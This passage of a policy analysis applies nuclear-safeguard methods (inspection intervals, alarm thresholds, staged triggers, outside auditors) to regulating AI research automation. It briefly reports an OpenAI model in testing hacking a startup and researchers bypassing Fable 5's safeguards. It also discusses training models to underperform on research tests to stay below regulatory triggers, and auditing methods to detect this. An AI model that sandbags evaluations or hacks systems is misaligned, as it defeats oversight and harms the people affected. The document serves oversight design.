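The government has tried the last two with AI companies. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which limits its role in military contracts. Rozenshtein called the designation legally dubious, but a federal appeals court upheld it in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In late June another AI developer agreed, at the government's request, to release its new models first to a small group of trusted partners. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser cited by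 Rozenshtein, the administration had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and imposed the controls only after it refused.

The government might want emergency powers over research automation to see a company's internal usage data within days, or to stop the company from starting a particular training run. Most of these tools, including export orders, would do neither, however fast the government used them.

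### Why a law might have to come before the trigger

If a trigger gives four months of warning and passing a law takes 12, the government can respond in time only if it completes most of the steps before the trigger is met. A legislature could pass a law in advance that specifies the condition, the response and the agency in charge. The agency would then have to confirm that the condition had been met and issue the order.

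Suppose a new law takes 12 months: one to notice and decide, two to draft, six to adopt and three to phase in. If the legislature has already passed the law and companies have prepared to comply, only the first month remains. That is fast enough for both Heron's capability milestone, which gives four months of warning, and its deployment milestone, which gives two. The regulator could therefore wait for the deployment milestone and act on better evidence, because the chance that progress will double will have risen from 30% to 50%.

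Fist and colleagues favor this kind of "if-then" policy. The government would specify which automated research activities could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. Once a company exceeded a threshold, it would have incentives to move computing power and staff to safety research or to new applications of existing AI. Fist and colleagues think concrete thresholds could also make compromise easier. Someone who doubts that AI will ever dramatically speed up research gives up little by agreeing to a rule that applies only if it does.

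They also worry that if serious harm came before governments had prepared, the public would demand action and politicians might choose something crude. Their example is a proposed ban on AI data centers, which would slow AI research but also keep people from using AI for other problems. Lawmakers can react quickly to incidents. In July 2026, two members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in the same week that an OpenAI model in testing hacked a startup, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Working out who may use such a switch, and on what evidence, takes much longer than introducing a bill.

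Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to shut down high-stakes AI experiments and limit how fast capabilities grow, along with emergency plans for a loss of control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also supported giving the government powers in advance. Days before the export order, he wrote that it should be able to block the release of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favoritism.

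Britain may get some powers in advance without an AI bill. In October 2026 the government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). The bill had not passed by the end of November. If it does, ministers could demand information about automated research much sooner than through a new act, although they may struggle to enforce the demand against a company with no staff or business in Britain.

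### Objections to legislating early

A law written early may fit the technology badly. The EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the Council and Parliament added one during the negotiations. If the EU had adopted the original text within a year, it would have had no rules designed for the systems that now automate research. Amending a law later doesn't always fix it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the 2026 amendments were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

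Thresholds for research automation would be even harder to get right. Anthropic used three wordings for its own threshold within five months, and the company had crossed the threshold under one reading of the first wording but not under another. If a legislature had put that wording into law, companies and regulators might have had to wait for a court or the next legislative session to settle its meaning.

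This is a good reason to keep numerical thresholds out of the law. A legislature could define the danger and the available responses, and let an agency set and update the thresholds. New York's law already gives its new AI office some room to do this for reporting. But the more the agency can decide alone, the more the law depends on the agency's judgment and independence.

Acting quickly also leaves less time to catch mistakes. The order against Anthropic followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. The government considered this a serious danger. Anthropic later tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same flaws, and that each could write the report's one demonstration attack. If Anthropic is right, even a few days of consultation could have shown that cutting off Fable 5 would do little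 for security. In Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames the controls on Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a secret letter, sent without warning, withdrew a technology worldwide. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government is going to switch models off, Congress should set standards and a process. This supports legislating early, because otherwise the government would have to stretch a law written for something else in an emergency. A law for research automation could let an order take effect at once but expire after 30 days unless the agency published its reasons and an independent body confirmed them. The regulator could still respond within days, and the company could contest the evidence within weeks.

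Opponents of new legislation also argue that existing law already covers much of what AI companies do. When a British parliamentary committee called in September 2026 for a comprehensive AI law, the government emphasized the role of existing regulators in its reply. Businesses that use AI in Britain have duties under data protection, equality and consumer law, among others. These laws can deal with a chatbot that misleads customers or a hiring tool that discriminates.

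Existing regulators are much less useful for research automation. A company that gives most of its research to AI agents may not mislead a customer, misuse personal data or discriminate against anyone, so regulators would probably have no grounds to intervene until the resulting model caused harm. By then it would be too late for the milestone to serve as a warning.

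## Detection deadlines in nuclear safeguards

A government that knows how long it needs to respond to a danger can work out how often to check for it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, has planned inspections this way since the late 1970s. It estimates how quickly a country could turn civilian nuclear material into a bomb and schedules inspections to detect missing material within that time. A regulator of AI research could use the same method, but would lack much of what makes it work for plutonium.

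### From a bomb back to an inspection date

Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must sign agreements accepting IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the model for these agreements. It gives the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", where diversion means taking material out of peaceful use. It adds that the risk of early detection should deter countries from diverting material.

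The text does not quantify "timely" or "significant". According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), an advisory group of technical experts proposed numbers for them in 1977, and the IAEA accepted these as provisional guidelines.

A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA can no longer rule out that a country could make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacturing. *Conversion time* is how long the country would need to turn the material into finished metal parts. The estimate is deliberately cautious. It assumes that the country already has the necessary plants, has tested the process and has built the rest of the bomb, and it leaves out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon.

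The IAEA's 2001 *Safeguards Glossary* gives these values:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or other unused compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
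| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The timeliness goal is the IAEA's target for how soon it detects a diversion. A country that wanted to cheat would do best to take the material just after an inspection, so the gap between inspections should be no longer than the goal. A store of separated plutonium therefore needs about 12 inspections a year, used fuel needs four, and low-enriched uranium needs one. The IAEA may accept longer gaps in a country where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

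### How thoroughly inspectors look

The IAEA chooses how many items to check in an inspection, aiming for a 90% chance of detecting a problem where it wants high assurance and a 20% chance where it accepts low assurance.

Suppose a storage site has 100 containers, each holding 2 kg of plutonium. A country would have to empty four of them to get 8 kg. If inspectors open containers at random and always recognize an empty one, they must open 44 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four. Six are enough for a 20% chance.

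Plants that handle powders and liquids are harder to check because inspectors have to measure material instead of counting containers. An IAEA booklet from the early 1980s gives the measurement uncertainty as about 1%. At a plant that processes 800 kg of plutonium a year, that is 8 kg, or one significant quantity. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras and seals, and keeps inspectors permanently at some larger plants.

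### The critics and the IAEA's replies

Cochran, a physicist who worked on nuclear policy at the Natural Resources Defense Council, accepts the estimate that turning metal into bomb parts takes 7 to 10 days. He calculates that Los Alamos took nine days or less to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. But he finds it puzzling that the IAEA then gives itself a month to detect that metal is missing. A country that took metal the day after an inspection could finish the parts about three weeks before the next inspection.

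He also thinks the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which would be expensive for a chronically underfunded agency. In the example above, a country would have to empty only two containers, and inspectors would have to open 69 of the 100 to keep their 90% chance.

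Cochran's most serious objection is that even detection within days would come too late. IAEA staff would barely have time to write a report for the agency's board, and diplomats would have no time to put pressure on the country. He therefore wants to stop countries without nuclear weapons from holding enough of this material for a bomb, or from running enrichment plants. If a country can make a bomb faster than others can respond, more frequent inspections can't solve the problem, and the country has to be kept further from being able to make one.

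In its booklet, the IAEA explained that detection time had to be only of the same order of magnitude as conversion time, meaning up to three times as long, so a conversion time of ten days allowed about a month for detection. It also described the goals as partly a matter of policy. A full inventory requires shutting down a plant and cleaning out its equipment, which often takes more than ten days, so a plant that did this every week or so would have no time to produce anything. The IAEA also thought a sudden diversion unlikely, because the next inventory would expose it and the country could instead leave the treaty legally with three months' notice. These are good reasons why inspectors can't meet a shorter deadline by inventories alone, but they don't give governments more time to respond.

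Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. The IAEA cannot physically stop a country from breaking its agreement. Its board can demand that the country correct the breach, report the country to the UN Security Council, and suspend the country's assistance and membership rights. Anything stronger is up to other governments, which are very reluctant to commit to sanctions in advance.

### From declared sites to whole countries

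After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned how far Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program had advanced. Even accurate accounting of declared material could not have revealed undeclared plants. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Model Additional Protocol, under which countries report more of their nuclear activities and give inspectors access to more places.

The IAEA now also plans its work for each country as a whole. Its analysts trace the plausible routes by which the country could get material for a bomb, including through secret plants, and then decide which steps to watch and how closely. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA defines detection time as the time available to detect a step on such a route, for example the time from the diversion of nuclear material to the end of the route.

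Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) conclude that the changes since 1991 have made safeguards much more effective. But the Washington research institute FDD (2017) complains that the IAEA's annual reports have gradually dropped technical information about whether the agency met its inspection goals. A schedule tailored to each country may be more sensible than a fixed one, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the IAEA is keeping to it.

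### Iran's breakout time

*Breakout time* is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It depends on how much enrichment remains to be done and how fast the country's plants can do it:

*breakout time = enrichment work needed ÷ enrichment capacity.*

By Cochran's figures, the time needed to produce one significant quantity depends heavily on the starting material. Enrichment work is measured in separative work units, and a small plant might do 5,000 a year. At that rate, one significant quantity takes about 13 months (about 5,400 units) to produce from natural uranium, but just over four months (about 1,800 units) from ordinary reactor fuel, which is already enriched to 4%. A country with plenty of this fuel could waste more of it and finish in about two months.

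Before the 2015 nuclear deal, US officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The deal limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium stockpile, which lengthened the estimate to about a year. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran built up its stockpile and enriched it further, which shortened breakout time again. In July 2024 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, put it at one or two weeks. When breakout took a year, monthly inspections would have left governments about 11 months to respond. By 2024 Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb between two monthly inspections, although making the uranium into metal parts would have taken longer.

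There is now too little information for a reliable estimate. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel and the United States' bombing campaign began that day. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, and Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran refuses to discuss new inspections while the US president threatens further attacks, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*.

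### An inspection interval for AI research

A regulator could derive a schedule for AI research in the same way. It would name the event it wants to prevent, choose an earlier state that inspectors can detect, and estimate the shortest plausible time from that state to the event. It would then subtract the time needed to confirm a finding and respond. If one inspection might miss the sign, several have to fit into the time that remains:

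*longest gap between inspections = (shortest path − confirmation time − response time) ÷ inspections needed.*

In this example with assumed numbers, the regulator wants an order in force before the pace of progress doubles at Heron's developer. Inspectors look for AI doing 30% of the company's research, which they could find in usage logs and computing records. The regulator assumes that a doubling could follow in as little as eight months, as it did for Heron. Confirming a finding takes one month, and responding takes four because the regulator has already drafted a rule. That leaves 8 − 1 − 4 = 3 months for detection.

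If every inspection were certain to find the sign, one every three months would do. Suppose instead that each has a 60% chance. The chance that *n* independent inspections find the sign is

*1 − 0.4ⁿ.*

Two inspections give an 84% chance of detection and three give 94%, so the regulator would have to inspect every month, three times in all, to reach the IAEA's 90%. Even three inspections may be too few, because the misses might not be independent. If the company runs some agents on a cluster that inspectors don't know about, every inspection will miss them for the same reason.

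If research speeds up, the path to the doubling gets shorter, but the five months for confirmation and response stay the same:

| Speed of research | Shortest path | Gap if inspections never miss | Gap if each has a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 8 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| 1.25 times as fast | 6.4 months | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 1.5 times as fast | 5.3 months | 10 days | 3 days |
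| Twice as fast | 4 months | No schedule works | No schedule works |

At 1.5 times the speed, the path is a third shorter, but inspectors have to come nine times as often. At 1.6 times, the path takes exactly five months, so even continuous monitoring would only just be enough. Beyond that, the regulator must respond faster or watch for an earlier sign, just as Cochran wanted to keep countries further from a bomb. Heron's test result came 12 months before the doubling. At twice the speed, that lead would be six months, which leaves one month for inspection, but the regulator would be acting on much weaker evidence.

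The IAEA rarely has to redo this calculation for a given material. Its 2001 and 2022 glossaries give the same conversion times, because the chemistry of plutonium does not change. An AI regulator would have to redo it every few months.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this problem for two countries that agree to pause AI development. If the country that is behind secretly continues, the leader must detect this and respond before its rival catches up:

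*detection delay + response delay < catch-up time.*

The countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a cheater could catch up faster each year. In Gan's illustrative numbers, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months after two years. Detection that takes ten months would be early enough at first but too late a year into the pause.

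Gan also finds that inspectors can deter cheating without a high chance of detecting it. In the baseline example, a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time is enough to make cheating no better than cooperating. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, and cutting that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring. A regulator that mainly wants companies to comply could therefore inspect less than one that must stop a company already determined to cheat.

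### Proposals that borrow from safeguards

Several proposals adapt parts of the nuclear system to AI. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the IAEA's tools. Of those it discusses in detail, a shared database of public information about AI looks the most feasible, because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by companies comes next. Lists of all the chips and other hardware in a data center, the closest match to an inventory of nuclear material, rank low because no international body can demand them.

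*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from an IAEA framework and compares ways of checking on AI development. Its criteria include how likely a method is to detect a violation quickly, how often it raises false alarms, and how long it takes to set up. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections of data centers can often replace technical methods that don't exist yet. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) plans trial audits and inspections of data centers for a later phase, and expects unique chip identifiers to make them easier.

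Inspections could also expose secrets, a risk that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts in order to prevent a race. The drug industry helped block inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because of the same worry. The IAEA's model agreement partly addresses it by letting inspectors examine especially sensitive designs on the country's premises without taking copies away. Inspectors at AI companies could likewise read agent logs on site and report only the share of research that AI does.

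Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, thinks computing is easier to monitor than nuclear technology because its supply chain has fewer essential companies. The most advanced chips depend on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, and one Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, ASML. But Brundage warns against expecting too much of a trusted inspector. Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about it.

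### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear accounting works because plutonium doesn't appear or disappear unnoticed. Inspectors add what a plant received to its opening stock, subtract what it shipped, and compare the result with what is there. They can't do this for an AI system's abilities, because those may improve when engineers give the system better tools. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people they inspect, but checking what an AI system can do may require comparable expertise.

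In AI, chips are the closest equivalent to the nuclear material that inspectors count, but inspectors would also need usage records to know what the chips were being used for.

An inventory would also fail to show that someone had copied a model, because the original would still be there, whereas taking plutonium from a container makes the container lighter. A copy costs almost nothing to make and can run anywhere with enough chips, so inspectors would have to watch for data leaving the company and for large, undeclared computing sites.

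There is also no agreement on how much research automation is dangerous. The IAEA's quantities are disputed by a factor of two to eight, but those disputes concern a fixed physical problem. A limit on computing power would become outdated as algorithms improved. In an example in Anthropic's safety policy, a company triples the efficiency of its algorithms every year. A plutonium limit that had to shrink that fast would fall from 8 kg to 2.7 kg after one year and 0.9 kg after two.

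Finally, inspectors need a right to enter. In June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force with the IAEA. No comparable treaty covers AI companies. METR could examine Anthropic's research this autumn only because Anthropic let it in. Without a law requiring it, the monthly schedule in the Heron example would last only as long as the company agreed to it.

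## Choosing alarm levels and matching responses to signals

In the example, if an inspector finds AI doing 30% of the research at Heron's developer, there are even odds that the pace of progress will double. Whether a regulator should act on those odds depends on how much harm the response would do if the alarm were false and how much it would prevent if the alarm were real.

### How sure a regulator has to be

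Let *p* be the probability that the crossing is real and *C* the cost of responding to a false alarm. *L* is the loss that a timely response to a real crossing would avert, minus the cost of the response itself. On average, responding costs *(1 − p) × C* and saves *p × L*, so it is worthwhile if

*p > C ÷ (C + L).*

The costs and losses in this table are invented and in arbitrary units:

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Loss averted if it is real | Respond if the probability is above |
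|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly reports on AI use | 1 | 24 | 4% |
| Outside inspection | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Limits on using AI for research | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Halt to training | 150 | 100 | 60% |

At Heron's capability milestone, the chance of a doubling is 30%, which justifies reports and an inspection. At the deployment milestone, the chance rises to 50%, which justifies limits but not a halt.

A late response averts less loss, so a regulator needs to be more certain that the alarm is right before acting on it. If the limits took effect so late that they averted 10 units of loss instead of 60, the regulator would have to be 80% sure before imposing them.

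Nobody knows the real values, and people disagree most about the loss. Someone who thinks limits would avert a loss 1,000 times their cost should accept them at a probability of 0.1%, while someone who thinks they would avert a loss only half their cost should wait for 67%. People can agree more easily on steps that cost little. Fist and colleagues chose their 23 recommendations partly on this basis, requiring each to cost little or bring clear benefits even if research automation turns out not to be dangerous. The government doesn't need an alarm to justify a step whose benefits would cover its cost even in that case. One of the recommendations is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would also help the government assess other AI risks.

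### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the chance of a crossing is 5% per quarter, and an alarm detects 80% of crossings but also sounds in 10% of the quarters without one. In 1,000 quarters there would be 50 crossings, and the alarm would detect 40. It would also sound in 95 of the other 950 quarters. Only 40 of its 135 alarms, about 30%, would be correct, because quarters without a crossing are much more common.

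If a second, independent alarm of the same quality also sounds, the odds improve a good deal. It would sound in 32 of the 40 real cases and in about 10 of the 95 false ones, so about 77% of the double alarms would be real. But a regulator that waited for both would miss 18 of the 50 crossings. Other rules strike a different balance:

| Rule for responding | Crossings caught, out of 50 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
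|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Either of two | 48 | 181 | 21% |
| Both of two | 32 | 10 | 77% |
| At least two of three | 45 | 27 | 63% |

Given the probabilities in the first table, a regulator could order reports and inspections when either of two alarms sounds, but should wait until both do before imposing limits.

The right response to the same alarm also changes as automation advances. If the chance of a crossing rose to 20% per quarter, 67% of single alarms would be real, which would be enough to justify even a halt. A regulator should therefore review its alarm levels regularly, even if the alarms haven't changed.

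### Signals that share a source

The 77% figure assumes that the two alarms go wrong for unrelated reasons, but signals from one company's data often go wrong together. A new model can raise test scores, AI use and staff's estimates of their own productivity in the same month, whether or not research speeds up. The company may also use the same AI model to grade several of the measures, as Anthropic did when Claude judged both its own share of the research and its own success at coding.

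Suppose the second alarm also sounds 90% of the time when the first is real, and 60% of the time, instead of 10%, when the first is false. Both alarms would then sound for 36 real crossings and 57 false ones. Only 39% of double alarms would be real, compared with about 30% of single alarms.

Evidence from outside the company is more independent, but it may miss what happens inside. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues noted that Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested faster progress, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up. If a regulator had treated these as two equally good alarms, one sounding and one silent, it would have put the chance of a crossing at only 9%. METR's November assessment then supported Anthropic's figures. Epoch AI's index was a weaker detector for this purpose because it doesn't include Anthropic's unreleased models. An outside evaluator who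 tests those models inside the company can provide independent evidence that covers them.

### Staged triggers

Because early signs are less certain, a regulator can start with light, reversible steps and save more burdensome ones for stronger evidence. A capability signal, such as Heron's test score, would lead to more frequent reporting, access for outside evaluators and preparations for better security. A signal from internal use would lead to an inspection and, if the inspectors confirmed it, limits. Measurements of how much research had sped up would then help the regulator decide whether to keep or lift the limits.

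The early steps also make the later ones faster. If the outside evaluator sends Heron's test results to the regulator in May, the regulator can immediately require monthly reports on AI use, and will have the June figures in July.

Staging also avoids many unnecessary limits. Of 100 models with Heron's test scores, 60 would come into heavy use and 30 would double the pace of progress. A regulator that imposed limits at the capability milestone would limit all 100 models, 70 of them unnecessarily. If it waited for heavy use, it would limit 60, 30 of them unnecessarily, and would still catch all 30 doublings if the usage reports came in time.

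OpenAI took reversible steps on uncertain evidence in August 2026, though the danger was cyberattacks rather than AI research automation. It couldn't rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities in its safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. The July hacking incident was part of the reason. Reversible steps can still take a lot of computing power. Monitoring used about 20% as much as the model activity it covered.

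### When companies can influence the signal

Once a metric has consequences, a company has a reason to keep it below the trigger. For example, it could train a model to do badly on research tests. To catch this, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests that auditors give the model extra training on research tasks, which should bring out any hidden ability. It also suggests that they use AI systems to search the company's research records for signs that staff trained the model to underperform. Some of the tests should be private so that the company can't prepare for them.

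Usage figures are easier to influence. A company could count a project as human-led because an employee approved the plan, or divide it so that each piece appears to need little AI. Using several metrics makes this harder. For example, a company that reported that AI did only 10% of its research would have to explain why agents used half of its research computing and staff spent most of their time checking AI's work.

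The rule for combining the metrics also affects how easily a company can block a response. If the regulator responds only when all three metrics are above their triggers, the company has to lower just one, but if two are enough, it has to lower at least two. Using several metrics still offers little protection if the company produces all the data, so outsiders should collect at least some of it.

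### Limits and rivals

A limit on one company may let a less careful rival take the lead. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. Dario Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

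Limiting one company averts less of the loss if a rival soon reaches the same danger. In the first table, reducing the averted loss from 60 to 20 would raise the probability needed to justify limits from 40% to 67%. A trigger for a single company also penalizes careful measurement, because a company that measures its own automation well may face limits before a rival that doesn't.

A government could avoid both problems by limiting every company with similarly capable models once any of them crossed the threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei favors common limits among companies in democratic countries. He notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

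Limits on US companies would not stop foreign competitors. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States in raw AI capability. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying US models and methods. On that estimate, the US could keep such limits in place for a while without losing its lead, but probably not for several years.

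### When to end a response

A regulator can't simply lift a limit on AI use when AI's share of research falls, because the limit itself lowers that share, whether or not the danger has passed. Measurements of the pace of progress have a similar problem. If the limit works, the pace never doubles, and the data look the same as they would after a false alarm.

It makes more sense to tie the end of a response to its purpose. If the regulator imposed limits because the company's security was too weak, it should lift them once outsiders confirm that the security is good enough. If it doubts the alarm itself, it can relax the limits gradually and watch what happens. OpenAI did something similar after the hacking incident, when it checked its research workloads one by one before restarting them.

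Measuring acceleration is most useful for deciding when to end a response that hasn't affected research, such as extra reporting. Even then, the measurement could take most of a year, which is another reason for burdensome limits to expire unless the regulator renews them.

### What existing proposals rely on

*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson 2025), written for the research group Forethought, proposes two warning signs. A company that sees either one should pause development unless it has strong protections in place, including security that can withstand a state attacker and outside approval of high-stakes decisions. The first sign is that software progress over 18 months matches what would have taken three years at the 2020–23 pace, plausibly because of AI. The second is that AI can do many research tasks alone. The signs are meant to give warning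 before AI makes software progress three times as fast, which Davidson considers dangerous.

The long measurement period makes a lucky streak less likely to cause a false alarm, but it also delays the warning. If progress suddenly doubled in speed, it would take 18 months to accumulate three years' worth. If it suddenly tripled, the sign would appear nine months after the speedup, long after the company had reached the dangerous level. If AI is very likely the cause, Davidson would accept a year's worth of progress in six months, which would shorten the delays to six and three months. He includes the test of research tasks because he recognizes that the other sign would come too late if progress accelerated suddenly.

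Clymer and colleagues define two thresholds. A company crosses the first when working without AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, they want its staff to understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its models, and to have tools that detect agents misusing computing power. The second threshold is AI that could improve itself to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little human help and limited computing power. By then, they want companies to disclose the resulting risks quickly to their governments and to be able to prevent theft of their software. They call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and give no metric for the second. A regulator would have to make the thresholds measurable before using them.

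The AI Futures Project would start strict limits at about the point where AI fully automates coding. Companies might have to use 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research with published results, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. In August, the team's median forecasts for automated coding ranged from 2027 to 2030. The project warned that if governments waited until everyone agreed that coding had been automated, companies might already have passed more dangerous milestones.

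Another of its options is to bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finishes training. This rule automatically gets stricter as progress speeds up. If time horizons double every seven months, the newest model's horizon is about 2.4 times as long as a nine-month-old model's. If they double every 3.6 months, it is about 5.7 times as long.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists a speed limit among five principles for legislation. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. This trigger doesn't require measuring acceleration, because the wait starts when training ends. But someone has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable, and a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

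*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the proposed wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months if it applied to every improvement from January 2027. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modeling, so they are not independent evidence.

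*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a trigger based on whether staff understand their company's research, rather than on speed. Auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until auditors verified that staff had filled the gaps in their understanding. Repeated failures would bring wider restrictions. If staff didn't adequately understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they didn't adequately understand 5% of it, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance.

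Staff might study the work just before an audit, so auditors would give short notice and look for evidence that staff had understood the work when they approved it. No leading AI company has tried these audits yet, and the grading standards need testing. But the audits would detect a company handing its research to AI while overall progress stays steady, a problem that Anthropic's threshold can miss.

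| Proposal | Signal | Lead | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: measured pace | Software progress has doubled in speed | None before a doubling, some before a tripling if the speed-up is gradual | Pause unless protections are in place |
| Davidson: tests | AI can do many research tasks alone | Possibly months, if tests come before internal use | The same |
| Clymer and colleagues | Heavy dependence on AI, or rapid self-improvement | Not specified, but safeguards must be ready beforehand | Oversight, disclosure and security |
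| Fist and colleagues | Thresholds still to be set | Depends on the thresholds, but preparation starts now | Incentives to shift resources to safety and applications |
| AI Futures Project | Automated coding | Uncertain, and lost if governments wait for consensus | Limits on computing power for capabilities research |
| Amodei | A significantly more capable model | Before the model helps improve its successors | Wait of 60 to 90 days |
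| Bodkin and colleagues | Staff can't explain their work | No fixed relation to the pace of progress | Pause on dependent releases |

### Who decides that a threshold has been met

A company that sets its own threshold can change it when it gets close to crossing it, as Anthropic showed by using three wordings in five months. Davidson would let a company adopt a new policy with a higher speed limit, and would make an exception if keeping to the limit meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. In a close race, several companies could claim that exception at once.

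An outside body could prevent this by setting the threshold and deciding when a company has met it. It would still have to correct bad thresholds, but when it changed one, it could apply the old threshold to models already in training and publish its reasons. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a leading developer's proposal to make CAISI the government's main institution for measuring recursive self-improvement.

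Measurement alone doesn't give an outside body any power. In September, Amodei compared evaluators embedded in AI companies to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's later essay partly answers this objection. He had already supported letting the government block unacceptably risky releases, and he now supports extending that power to internal training. Lifland supports the power but expects disputes over what counts as unacceptable, because risk assessment is still so imprecise.

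Auditors may also be lenient with a company that pays them or can withdraw their access. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest safeguard is mandatory auditing in which the company can't choose its auditor. A government could abuse its power by punishing a company it dislikes. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be harder under a fixed limit on computing power, which applies equally to every leading company, than under a system that depends on an assessor's judgment of risk.
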